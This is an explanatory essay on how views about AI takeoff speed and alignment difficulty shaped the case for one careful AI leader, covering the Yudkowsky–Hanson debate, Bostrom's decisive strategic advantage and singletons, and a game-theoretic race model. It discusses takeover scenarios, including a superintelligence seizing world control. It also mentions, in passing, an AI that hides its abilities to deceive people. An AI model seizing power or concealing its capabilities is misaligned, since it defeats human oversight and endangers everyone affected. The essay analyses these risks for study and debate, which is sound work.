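# How beliefs about takeoff and alignment difficulty shaped support for a single AI leader, 2008–2026

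## What the argument for a single AI leader says

The argument for a single AI leader is that the arrival of AI far more capable than humans will go better if one careful project, company or group of countries stays well ahead of everyone else. People who fear an AI catastrophe have made versions of it since 2008. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable systems, later used it to explain why careful companies should build them at all. By 2024 its supporters were applying it to the democracies, with China as the rival. Other people with the same fears reject it and want everyone to slow down together.

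In its simplest form, the argument starts from the premise that somebody will probably build AI that greatly exceeds human ability. The builders may not know how to make it do what they want, and finding out takes time. In a close race, a developer that stops to find out loses its place to one that keeps going, but a developer with a long lead can stop without losing its place. So anyone who cares about safety should want a careful developer to have a long lead, and perhaps should help it get one.

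Whether the argument holds depends mostly on how long the safety work takes and how quickly AI goes from human ability to far beyond it. Estimates of both vary enormously. The argument also assumes that the leader is careful and will stop when it should, and that the effort to get ahead doesn't push everyone else to go faster.

### The terms

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), calls this the control problem. He distinguishes it from the political problem of getting the people who command such AI to use it for the common good. Even a complete solution to the control problem would not stop a leader from being a tyrant.

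Alignment difficulty covers how much work and time alignment takes and whether developers can correct errors after they appear. If they can, they can do much of the work as they go, learning from each failure, but if the first serious error is fatal, they have to finish all of the work before one can occur.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), to far beyond it, usually called superintelligence. A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. With a six-month lead, the leader's system can be only slightly stronger than the rival's if progress is slow, or vastly stronger if progress is fast.

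Decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for a superiority large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that what counts as one depends on the period, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It is also hard to say whether anyone has ever had such an advantage. When Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, put the idea to an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one member proposed the American atomic monopoly, arguing that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities in the first year and built more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another member doubted this because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941–42. Grace added that even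 if the United States could have dominated the world this way, a small group inside it would have found it hard to do so. Her point also applies to AI, where the proposed leader is sometimes a state and sometimes a company of a few hundred people.

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gives the examples of a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart. A developer with a decisive lead could create a singleton by using its superior technology to keep others from catching up. But one could also come about without a leader, for example if most of the world came to accept and enforce the same moral code. Bostrom wants a good singleton because it could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to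 solve. His main worry is that a singleton might turn out bad. Other states can overtake or invade a badly run state, and its people can leave, but a bad singleton would have no outside rivals and its people would have nowhere else to go.

### What a lead is for

Supporters of a careful leader have wanted the lead for three different purposes, and their arguments from 2008 to 2026 don't all rely on the same one.

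Decisive action means the leader uses its AI to change the world's situation before anyone else can respond, for instance by making it impossible for others to build a dangerous system. This requires a large lead in capability, but the lead may need to last only weeks if the leader can do enough in that time.

Safety time is the chance to slow down and do alignment work. Bostrom gives the example of a control method that takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the AI is fully functional. The developer can't do this work in advance because it depends on the details of the finished system. In a tight race, a team that chose to do the work might lose the lead to a less careful one. Bostrom also considers safety measures that reduce performance instead of taking time. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer with a large lead could accept the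 slower speed until somebody found a better method. If no better method existed, the developer would have to use its lead to arrange enough global coordination, perhaps a singleton, to prevent the launch of the faster, more dangerous kind. In that case, safety time is useful only if it ends in decisive action or an agreement.

Denial means keeping a less careful or hostile actor from reaching advanced AI first. Slowing down makes this harder, because every month the leader gives to safety work shortens its lead over the rival. A company that promises both to stay ahead and to pause when necessary can keep both promises only if its lead is longer than the pause.

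Denial also has the weakness that building powerful AI first doesn't stop others from building it later. This may not matter much with a hostile government, since the leader would by then have powerful AI to defend itself with, but it matters a great deal with a careless developer. Bostrom expects that a large enough pool of competitors would include at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. If that team's AI escapes control six months after the leader's safe one appears, the leader has gained only six months. To gain more, the leader has to stop the careless team, persuade it to adopt the safe design, or contain the AI it builds.

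### Two ways to measure a takeoff

Bostrom measures takeoff speed by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. According to the research group AI Impacts, his book describes a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world economic output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, so even a slow takeoff by this definition would be the fastest growth in history. The test is about whether weaker AI will already have transformed the economy when the most powerful systems arrive.

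A comment on the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works out roughly where the line falls between slow and fast takeoff on Christiano's test. It assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Over the four years before that, AI output rose from almost nothing to 100% of human output, which, with a little ordinary growth, doubled the economy, so the takeoff just counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling takes the total from 1.125 to 2.25 times human output. In the four years before that, the economy grew by only about an eighth, plus ordinary growth, so the takeoff counts as fast even though AI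 output grew at a steady rate.

The same takeoff can be slow by one measure and fast by the other. If AI assistants and robots of less than human ability doubled world output in four years, and the first human-level system then turned itself into a superintelligence in three days, the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's measure and fast by Bostrom's. The result would be reversed if a laboratory built human-level AI, governments kept it out of the economy for twenty years while it gradually improved to superintelligence, and output doubled within a year of the ban's end.

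The same difficulty arises with real forecasts. Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for the funder Open Philanthropy measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to the point when it could automate 100%. His model's median for this is about three years, with 10% of runs under ten months and 10% over twelve years. But he also guesses that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year, because AGI would multiply the effort going into AI software more than tenfold. So his takeoff lasts about three years by his own measure and less than one by Bostrom's. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, reports that Davidson thinks "slow takeoff" is the wrong name for this, and compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. Another LessWrong post makes the same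 complaint in its title, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*.

Economic output can also be a poor guide to what AI can do. Davidson notes that even explosive progress could take time to affect output because of bottlenecks. Alexander reports two more reasons from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who expects an abrupt takeoff: regulators may keep useful but imperfect AI off the market, and an AI that plans to deceive people may hide its abilities.

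In the argument about a leader, Bostrom's measure helps to show how much capability a given number of months adds, and Christiano's bears on whether governments and rivals will have noticed what is happening and have strong AI of their own. As Alexander describes it, a sudden takeoff would leave whoever has the first AI in complete control of the process, while a gradual one would leave the outcome to the usual political and economic competition among many actors. In this debate, "fast takeoff" generally means one so short or abrupt that rivals and governments can't respond during it. "Slow takeoff" means that weaker systems have already transformed the economy before the most powerful ones arrive, and all of this could still happen within a few years.

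### An example: a leader six months ahead

In a hypothetical example, whose numbers are not forecasts, a careful developer reaches human-level AI six months before a careless rival. The careful developer pauses there to do extra safety work that it could not have done earlier, before letting its AI go on to superintelligence. The rival does not pause. Once each developer moves past human level, its takeoff, as Bostrom measures it, lasts as long as the other's.

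Let L be the length of the lead, S the time the leader spends on extra safety work, and T the length of takeoff. Counting from the day the leader reaches human level, the leader finishes at S + T and the rival at L + T. The leader therefore finishes first whenever S is smaller than L, whatever T is, and its remaining lead is L − S. The speed of takeoff determines how much of an advantage that remaining lead gives.

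| Extra safety work | Takeoff | Lead left | Decisive action | Safety time | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Three weeks | Five months | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| One month | Three years | Five months | Doubtful | Survives | Survives, for five months |
| Six months | Three weeks | None | Lost | Just enough | Lost |
| Six months | Three years | None | Lost | Just enough | Lost |
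| Ten years | Three weeks | None | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Ten years | Three years | None | Lost | Lost | Lost |

If the work takes one month and takeoff takes three weeks, the lead achieves everything its supporters hope for. The leader has a safe superintelligence after about seven weeks, when the rival is still more than four months short of human level.

If the takeoff lasts three years, the same leader finishes in month 37, when the rival is 31 months into its own 36-month takeoff. Whether the leader can still act decisively depends on how much difference the last five months of progress make. Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI forecasting, says on Planned Obsolescence that a six-month lead in AI would probably be decisive if it translated into a lead of centuries in weapons technology. This is why she prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft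 takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that a lead of between 0.3 and 3 years could be enough even in a gradual takeoff, though not if secrets also begin to leak ten times faster. Christiano was more sceptical in a comment in Grace's reading group. He agreed that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise, but short of that he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He thought others would be more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets by force than to let the firm take over theirs. On that view, a five-month lead might be useful to a large state but much less useful to a company.

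Six months of safety work uses up the whole lead, so the leader and the rival begin their takeoffs on the same day. If takeoff lasts three weeks, one week gained by luck is a third of the total, so a safe superintelligence and an unsafe one are about equally likely. A tie is less alarming if takeoff lasts three years, because governments can step in and the rival may copy the leader's safety methods. A longer takeoff also weakens the example's assumption that safety work must come before takeoff. If the leader can do that work on the systems it builds during takeoff, three years is more than enough time for it, and a developer with no lead could do it too. A slow takeoff can therefore provide some of the time that a lead was supposed to provide, at least to developers who want to use it.

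If the alignment work takes ten years, a six-month lead covers only a twentieth of it. The rival finishes in less than seven months if takeoff is fast, and in three and a half years if it is slow. The leader could skip the work and still finish first, but it would then have an AI it can't control, the same outcome it wanted to stop the rival from causing. That leaves only two options. The leader might use a weaker system that it can already control to stop everyone else, an idea that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later developed. Or the rivals might agree to stop, and a three-year takeoff would at least give governments some time to negotiate.

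A lead helps most when alignment needs some extra work, but no more than the lead allows time for. If alignment needs no extra work, a developer loses nothing by being careful, and a lead doesn't make its system safer. If it needs a few months, a six-month lead can make the difference between a safe system and an unsafe one. If it needs ten years, no developer could realistically hold a long enough lead. Lengthening a lead from six months to nine makes that difference only if the work takes between six and nine months, so the value of the extra three months depends on how likely that is. Someone who thinks the work will take somewhere between three months and a year has good reason to want the extra time. For someone who is nearly certain that it will take ten years, the extra time is almost useless, and it would help more if rivals stopped too.

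## Yudkowsky, Hanson and the plan for one careful project, 2008

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit that later became MIRI, planned to build the first safe superintelligence itself. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had originally wanted to build AI as fast as possible because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have good values. His essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes how, in late 2002, he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised what they would really have done. By 2008 he thought the most likely cause of a catastrophe was a well-meaning researcher who understood the problem poorly. The institute therefore aimed to work out how to build what he called a Friendly AI, one whose goals are good for people and stay that way, before anyone else built an AI without knowing how to give it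 such goals.

### Why one team might be enough

Yudkowsky (2008) gives the strategic reasoning in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He sorts strategies for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if a single group refuses. A majoritarian strategy needs most people or most countries to cooperate, which usually takes decades. A local strategy needs only enough talent and money in one place to complete a particular task. He writes that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but much easier than pushing through a global political change.

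Giving up AI altogether would require unanimity, which Yudkowsky considers impossible. A majoritarian strategy, which needs most but not all developers to cooperate, could work if no single AI were able to cause a global catastrophe. Researchers could then copy each other's successes, and governments could make them publish their safety methods or penalise those whose AIs did damage. Some researchers would still fail to make their AIs safe, but the friendly majority of AIs would limit the damage.

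That fails if there is a first-mover effect, meaning that the future depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself. Yudkowsky's example is humans and chimpanzees, which are very close relatives. Humans crossed the important thresholds a little earlier and ended up with all the technology. If AI is like this, it won't help that most AIs are friendly when the first one isn't. But a single team could determine the outcome by succeeding once, if it did so "on the first try, before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard".

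Yudkowsky considered a sharp jump in intelligence likely, but his argument for preparing for one doesn't depend on certainty. If no jump comes, a team that has learned to build a Friendly AI can help the majority of developers do the same. A plan designed for slow progress has no such fallback if a jump comes. This is a good reason to start safety research early but a weaker reason to try to build the AI first, because trying to win could make a slow transition worse, for example by encouraging others to hurry.

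He also considered making people more intelligent first, so that they could solve the problem better. He expected biological methods to take too long, though he wrote that he might switch jobs if someone found an easier and safer technique.

### Yudkowsky's case in the debate

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated these ideas with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson already knew the argument because he had commented on Yudkowsky's 2006 draft of the chapter. MIRI published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), posted towards the end of the debate, Yudkowsky listed his positions without defending them.

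The list starts from the claim that a well-designed mind would need less data and less computation than a human brain, so a small group of programmers could teach it. At some point the AI would become able to improve itself, and each improvement would help it find others until it neared the limits of its hardware. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces this "intelligence explosion" to I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1965. The important point for the institute's plan was that the explosion would be local, happening inside one project instead of across the whole economy.

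Yudkowsky expected takeoff to be fast, but he didn't insist on days or weeks. He measured time by how many steps a processor running at two billion cycles a second can perform one after another, which is about 10^15 in a week and 10^19 in a century. He considered this range narrow, so he thought a process that happened at all would probably not fall in the part that humans find slow. He said his argument would still hold if takeoff took two years, or about 10^17 steps.

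Yudkowsky expected an unfriendly AI by default. In his scenario, researchers with shallow insights build a system that improves itself haphazardly. Its values may drift as it makes changes that improve it in other ways. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to guarantee that further changes won't affect its values, and from then on it keeps whatever values it has reached. A Friendly AI would need that guarantee from the beginning, and the guarantee would have to hold through a billion successive modifications.

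Yudkowsky wrote that tests aren't enough to show that an AI has acquired the intended values. He also thought good intentions wouldn't help much, since most researchers have them. In his view, a careful team would stand out by understanding that one mistake could be fatal and by being able to tell a strong assurance from a weak one. This made alignment very demanding, and almost all of the work had to come before takeoff.

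Yudkowsky also did not want the programmers to choose the AI's values themselves. Under his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. It would then rewrite itself to serve the wishes on which humanity as a whole would most agree. He preferred a superintelligence that gave the world better rules and then faded into the background, but he considered himself barred from programming that in. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he had written that deciding what a Friendly AI should want wasn't the hardest part of the problem. He compared it to explaining why one wants to fly to London, which is easier than explaining a Boeing 747.

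These beliefs support the conclusion that the first AI has to be friendly, but they don't show that a careful team would build it first. If a few insights are enough to start an intelligence explosion, a small careless team can start one too, and it can skip the safety work. Yudkowsky's view of alignment implies that this work would take a very long time, and nothing in his case for local self-improvement gives the careful team a long enough lead to do it. The plan could still work if the team did most of the safety work years before anyone could build the AI. Its success therefore depended on how early the team started and how much of the work could be done without the finished system.

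### Hanson's case for shared progress

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that asks investors for money to improve a set of tools that help make better tools. It keeps the improvements to itself until it suddenly takes over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create a set of tools that improved one another. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the first mouse they had seen, along with hypertext, video conferencing and email. Engelbart understood better than almost anyone what computers would become, and a skilled team worked on his plan for years. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Engelbart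 lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson explained that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

Hanson argued that innovations in one part of the economy depend on innovations everywhere else, so a group that isolates itself to protect its secrets also cuts itself off from most progress. In his view, small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but groups that traded and shared were too, and they remained far ahead. He therefore expected software to become smarter gradually, along with the rest of the world economy.

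Hanson accepted that a new technology can produce a single winner, and he listed conditions that make the gap between competitors larger or smaller. The gap grows when quality depends on a few crucial design choices or when past wins help a competitor win again, and it shrinks when information leaks or firms depend on each other for supplies. One early form of life seems to have eliminated all the others on Earth. Farming and industry spread their gains much more widely, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. On this view, anyone worried about a dominant AI project should want information to keep leaking.

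Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. He thought the most important factor was how directly a competitor's output feeds into its next round of improvement. A better mouse makes a programmer slightly faster without changing the programmer's brain, while an AI that improved its own design would be improving the system that makes the improvements. He also expected insights to matter more in AI than in ordinary engineering, which would leave bigger gaps between projects. He thought AIs built on different designs would have trouble using each other's advances.

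The historical evidence doesn't show whether Yudkowsky or Hanson was right. Engelbart's failure shows that a good plan for building tools that improve tools can fail, but in his case humans were still doing all the improving. Yudkowsky's best precedent, the rise of the human species, is a single case from long before rivals could catch up through markets or publications. They disagreed about whether AI would depend on a few large insights or thousands of small ones, and nobody could test that in 2008.

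Shared progress alone wouldn't have satisfied Yudkowsky either. He wrote that even if many unfriendly AI projects advanced in step and traded with each other, the AIs might reach a compromise, take off together and consume the biosphere. A balance of power among AIs protects humans only if some of the powerful ones care about humans or still need them. Hanson's argument about speed doesn't show that any of them would, so someone could accept it and still think alignment was urgent.

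### Total war, and whether to want a singleton

The debate turned to the subject of war after Yudkowsky described a state one day ahead in running human-level researchers as software. If advanced nanotechnology already existed, he suggested, those researchers might reach a hundred thousand times human speed within an hour and a million times in the next. The state could publish its methods so that everyone else could join in, but it would then have to trust that none of its partners was hiding a trick that made their own researchers ten times faster. Carl Shulman, a guest in the debate, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would leave such a technology to a private firm. He added that a state with a lead might use it to disarm the world's dictatorships.

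Hanson replied on 29 November in a post called "Total Tech Wars". He argued that any conflict can look like a total war to people who believe that the other side wants complete victory and that one side can gain only what the other loses. They then refuse to share anything, tolerate little disagreement on their own side and put all their resources into winning. Once a substantial group believes this, others may have to act the same way, which makes the belief self-fulfilling. Hanson thought people already exaggerated the advantage of moving first, and he pointed to a long record of wasteful government projects meant to win technological races.

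Hanson conceded part of the scenario. If one group made the last breakthrough needed to run human minds on computers when computers were already very cheap, it might gain enormous wealth. If it believed it was in a total war, it might turn that wealth into overwhelming military power. But he argued that every big technology creates winners, and most winners in a peaceful economy don't use their gains to attack anyone. He wanted to know why this technology should be different, and he asked people not to talk about it in ways that could bring about such a war.

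Yudkowsky objected to the phrase. He called the situation "winner take all" and said that this didn't imply fighting. He thought the technology was simply like that, and that avoiding such an outcome would take a special effort that might fail. He asked Hanson what he would do if large local jumps were real. Hanson answered that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight for himself or for those who most shared his values. Yudkowsky thought Hanson was giving up too early, and that someone who came to believe in local jumps should first ask how to avoid a war.

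Yudkowsky and Hanson could both be right, since a technology might favour whoever gets it first, and an announced plan to get it first might still make everyone else race. Hanson's warning hardly applied to the institute, which in 2008 was too small and obscure to make a government feel threatened. It would apply much more strongly to a state or a rich company that adopted the same plan.

The two also disagreed about whether a singleton would be good. This is a separate question from how fast AI develops, since people who expect slow progress might still agree to create a singleton, and people who expect a fast takeoff might dread one. Yudkowsky feared a future in which many independent powers could attack each other at any time. They would spend vast resources on defence and race to seize whatever was left, until most of the beings in the universe did little except compete to survive and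 reproduce. He thought a good singleton could prevent this. One reader had much the same worry as Bostrom and expected even a democratic singleton to fall to a tyrant eventually. Yudkowsky thought the corrupting effect of power was a human trait that a well-designed AI needn't have.

Hanson wrote that it wasn't obvious people would reject a singleton if they could choose the kind, but he was wary of the war that creating one might take. He also doubted that using people's extrapolated wishes made the plan fair. In reply to *What I Think, If Not Why*, he argued that one group would still be choosing the method, however many people's wants the AI took into account, and that many others would regard an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky answered that someone who volunteers to divide a pie equally is not on the same moral level as someone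 who takes all of it.

That is a fair answer about motives, but it wouldn't reassure a rival government, which would have to believe that the AI really was going to divide the pie. Yudkowsky had said that even an AI's own builders couldn't establish its values by testing, and outsiders would have less evidence than the builders. A rival government might reasonably try to stop the project even if the builders had good intentions and a correct design.

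### Secrecy and the two-year takeoff

Hanson also responded to the remark that a two-year takeoff would be fast enough. He pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was not unprecedented.

The two-year version of the argument therefore depends on secrecy, because rivals and governments that knew about the takeoff would have time to copy the project, bargain with it or attack it. If the takeoff stayed hidden, they would have as little chance to respond in two years as in two weeks. Some readers thought secrecy was manageable and cited Apple and hedge funds' source code as examples. Another reader imagined an insider threatening to go public unless the team changed the values programmed into the AI.

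Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* and the discussion below it, Wei Dai (2025) returned to an old dispute with the institute over this plan. Dai pointed to cryptographic systems with published security proofs that turned out years later to be insecure because a proof had relied on a mistaken assumption. The whole research community had been looking for flaws in those systems, and the problem was much simpler than Friendly AI. A small team working fast and in secret would have much less reason to trust its own checks. Dai thought it lucky that the institute's ideas had fallen far short of working, because if they had almost worked, the institute might well have destroyed the world.

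One person who replied to Dai defended the plan by arguing that somebody would eventually build superintelligence anyway. They added that a large international project would probably overlook many of the same problems and put its own people in a position to seize power, and that if it waited for the world's consent, someone else would go first. This defence is strongest when a careless rival is close to finishing. In 2008 nobody appeared to be close, and the institute could have published its safety work and invited criticism for years without giving up any lead.

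### The 2011 debate and the 2013 paper

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, and neither gave up his position. Their book includes a transcript of the debate and Yudkowsky's technical report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013). The report frames the disagreement about speed in terms of returns, asking how much ability an AI gains when it uses its abilities to improve itself, and whether the gains shrink with each round.

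If each improvement leads on average to 0.8 further improvements of the same size, a hundred improvements produce another four hundred in total and the process dies out. If each leads to 1.2, the process keeps growing until it reaches some other limit. The two sides could in principle estimate these returns, for instance from the history of computing or the evolution of the human brain. But high returns would not mean that the growth happens inside one project. If improvements spread quickly, the whole industry could accelerate together, as Hanson expected.

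MIRI had meanwhile begun to put technical research ahead of strategy. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant said he supported the change partly because "we need to start making technical progress since no one else will". MIRI eventually gave up hope of building a safe superintelligence itself and called for an international halt.

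## Bostrom's decisive advantage and the race model, 2013–2014

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, took up the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson about whether one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. He asked how long takeoff would last, how far apart the leading projects would be, whether the gap would give the first one a decisive strategic advantage, and whether it would then form a singleton. He concluded that a single winner was quite likely, but he didn't want projects to race for that position. A mathematical model he had published with two colleagues the year before helps explain why.

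### From takeoff speed to a single winner

Bostrom treats the speed of takeoff as the amount and quality of design work going into the system, divided by how hard the system is to improve, which he calls recalcitrance. He expected the design work to increase, first because a promising system attracts money and researchers, and later because the system passes the "crossover," where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. He thought recalcitrance might be low, because there might already be enough computers to run many copies of the system, and because a machine that read as well as a ten-year-old but far faster could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks.

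In one of Bostrom's illustrations, a system's capability has been doubling every 18 months when it reaches the crossover. The next doubling takes seven and a half months, and within 18 months the system is a thousand times more capable. Bostrom didn't offer this as a forecast, but he thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. A slow takeoff would leave time to negotiate treaties and try out different safety methods. In a moderate one, governments could use existing institutions but could hardly build new ones. In a fast one, they could rely only on earlier preparations.

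He then compared these speeds with the gaps between the first and second countries to develop six military and space technologies.

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
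| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

The 1955 date refers to the first Soviet bomb that got most of its power from fusion. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb with some fusion in 1953.

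All six gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. If AI projects are similarly spaced, the leader in a fast takeoff will almost certainly finish before any other project starts its own. In a slow takeoff, several projects will take off at the same time. In a moderate one, either could happen.

Six cases are a small sample, and they all come from state programmes with enormous budgets. Bostrom suggested that mathematical discoveries might be a closer comparison for AI because they don't require factories. Academics discovered two of the main ideas in public-key cryptography in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known both since the early 1970s. The gap was again a few years, although the academics didn't know anyone was ahead of them.

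A leader might still win decisively when two takeoffs overlap. Bostrom's example is a takeoff that lasts a year, with the leader six months ahead. The leader reaches the crossover in month 9 and superintelligence in month 12, while the follower doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. Grace pointed out that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that others are improving about as fast. The leader would have to keep its six-month lead during the period when others could most easily catch up.

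Whether the leader could do so depends partly on how easily others can copy it. A government might also tax the leader, break it up or take it over. Bostrom thought states would probably nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to takeoff, if they noticed it in time. But a follower that falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries, and an AI has no employees who might sell its secrets. He thought even a rival watching closely might need many months to switch to the leader's approach. A member of Grace's reading group objected that a government able to see the code could just run it. Another answered that the government might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, or might have the wrong computers.

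### Would the winner take over?

The United States had the only atomic bombs for 49 months and didn't use them to create a singleton. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann argued for threatening or launching a first strike. The American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946. It would have given an international agency control of nuclear technology and prevented any great power from vetoing the punishment of violators. Stalin rejected the plan because other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies.

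Bostrom gives several reasons why a human organisation might hold back in this way. States rarely gamble everything on a small chance of gaining much more. Leaders follow moral rules and worry that a takeover will go wrong. Conspirators have reason to fear one another: if sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and exclude the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the other twenty-five. Conquest also usually brings heavy losses. A superintelligent AI might have none of these inhibitions, and its technology could let it take over with few losses. Bostrom imagines a country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone. He isn't sure there would be a good moral objection to it using that power to set up a fair and representative world government.

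This part of the argument is more convincing for an AI that acts on its own than for people who control an obedient one. If the careful leader solves the control problem, the decision goes back to a human group, with its divisions and its reluctance to use force. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that members of such a group could still betray one another, although new technology might help them make binding agreements. Someone who supports a careful leader because it will stop everyone else therefore has to explain why it would do so.

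In a guest contribution to Grace's reading group, Paul Christiano questioned whether a small project could get that far. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group gains more by selling or leasing them than by keeping them, and if the group does keep them, the larger world overtakes it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to compete with everyone else. One reader replied that instead of outproducing the whole world, the team could aim just to overpower the main armies, or could steal what others produced.

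Christiano answered that even a thousandfold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that stealing works only for someone who is better at it than everyone else. He did see one way a small firm might win. If AI research suddenly became the most important resource in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources by value could suddenly hold 90%. But that again required a change too fast for others to anticipate. His figures are much less reassuring if the leader is a state, because a country that produces a quarter of the world's output would need only a threefold increase to match all the others combined.

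### Why a leader needs time to spare

Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom thought people would probably get only one chance to solve the control problem, and he expected theory and foresight to help more than trial and error. But no matter how much of the work was done early, the people building the final system would still have to implement the best solution and improvise whatever was missing.

A lead could give a project time to study how to control AI. In one of Bostrom's examples, a careful project makes working computer copies of human brains six months before anyone else. If the copies run at 100,000 times human speed, they can study the problem for the equivalent of 50,000 years before a rival has copies of its own. Ordinary researchers with the same lead would have only six months, and with a rival close behind, they might not be able to use even that.

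*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety a team gives up when it has rivals. Each team has a skill level, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so safety slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper then solves for the Nash equilibrium, a set of safety levels at which no team could do better by changing only its own.

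Suppose team A has a skill of 1.2, team B has 0.9, enmity is 0.6, and both teams know all this. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.4, and B can win with a safety level just under 0.5, which is worth about 0.5 to B. Letting A win is worth only 0.32 to B, because it gives an 80% chance of an outcome B values at 0.4. So B will race, and A has to be less safe to stay ahead.

A stops cutting safety at 0.5. Its score is then 0.7, so B would have to cut its own safety below 0.2 to win, and winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.2 to B. Letting A win is worth exactly 0.2 to B, so B has no reason to race any harder. A, the better team, builds the first AI with a 50% chance of disaster, having halved its safety because B was close behind.

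When the teams know each other's skill, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here that is 0.3 divided by 0.6, or 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would make A completely safe. But if A extended its lead to 0.4 in a way that raised enmity to 0.8, the chance of disaster would still be 50%. In this model, helping one side pull ahead doesn't make the world safer if enmity rises in proportion to the lead.

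Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when chance determines each team's skill. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's skill | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
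| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, more enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, so does giving teams more information. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to take them as well. The race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own.

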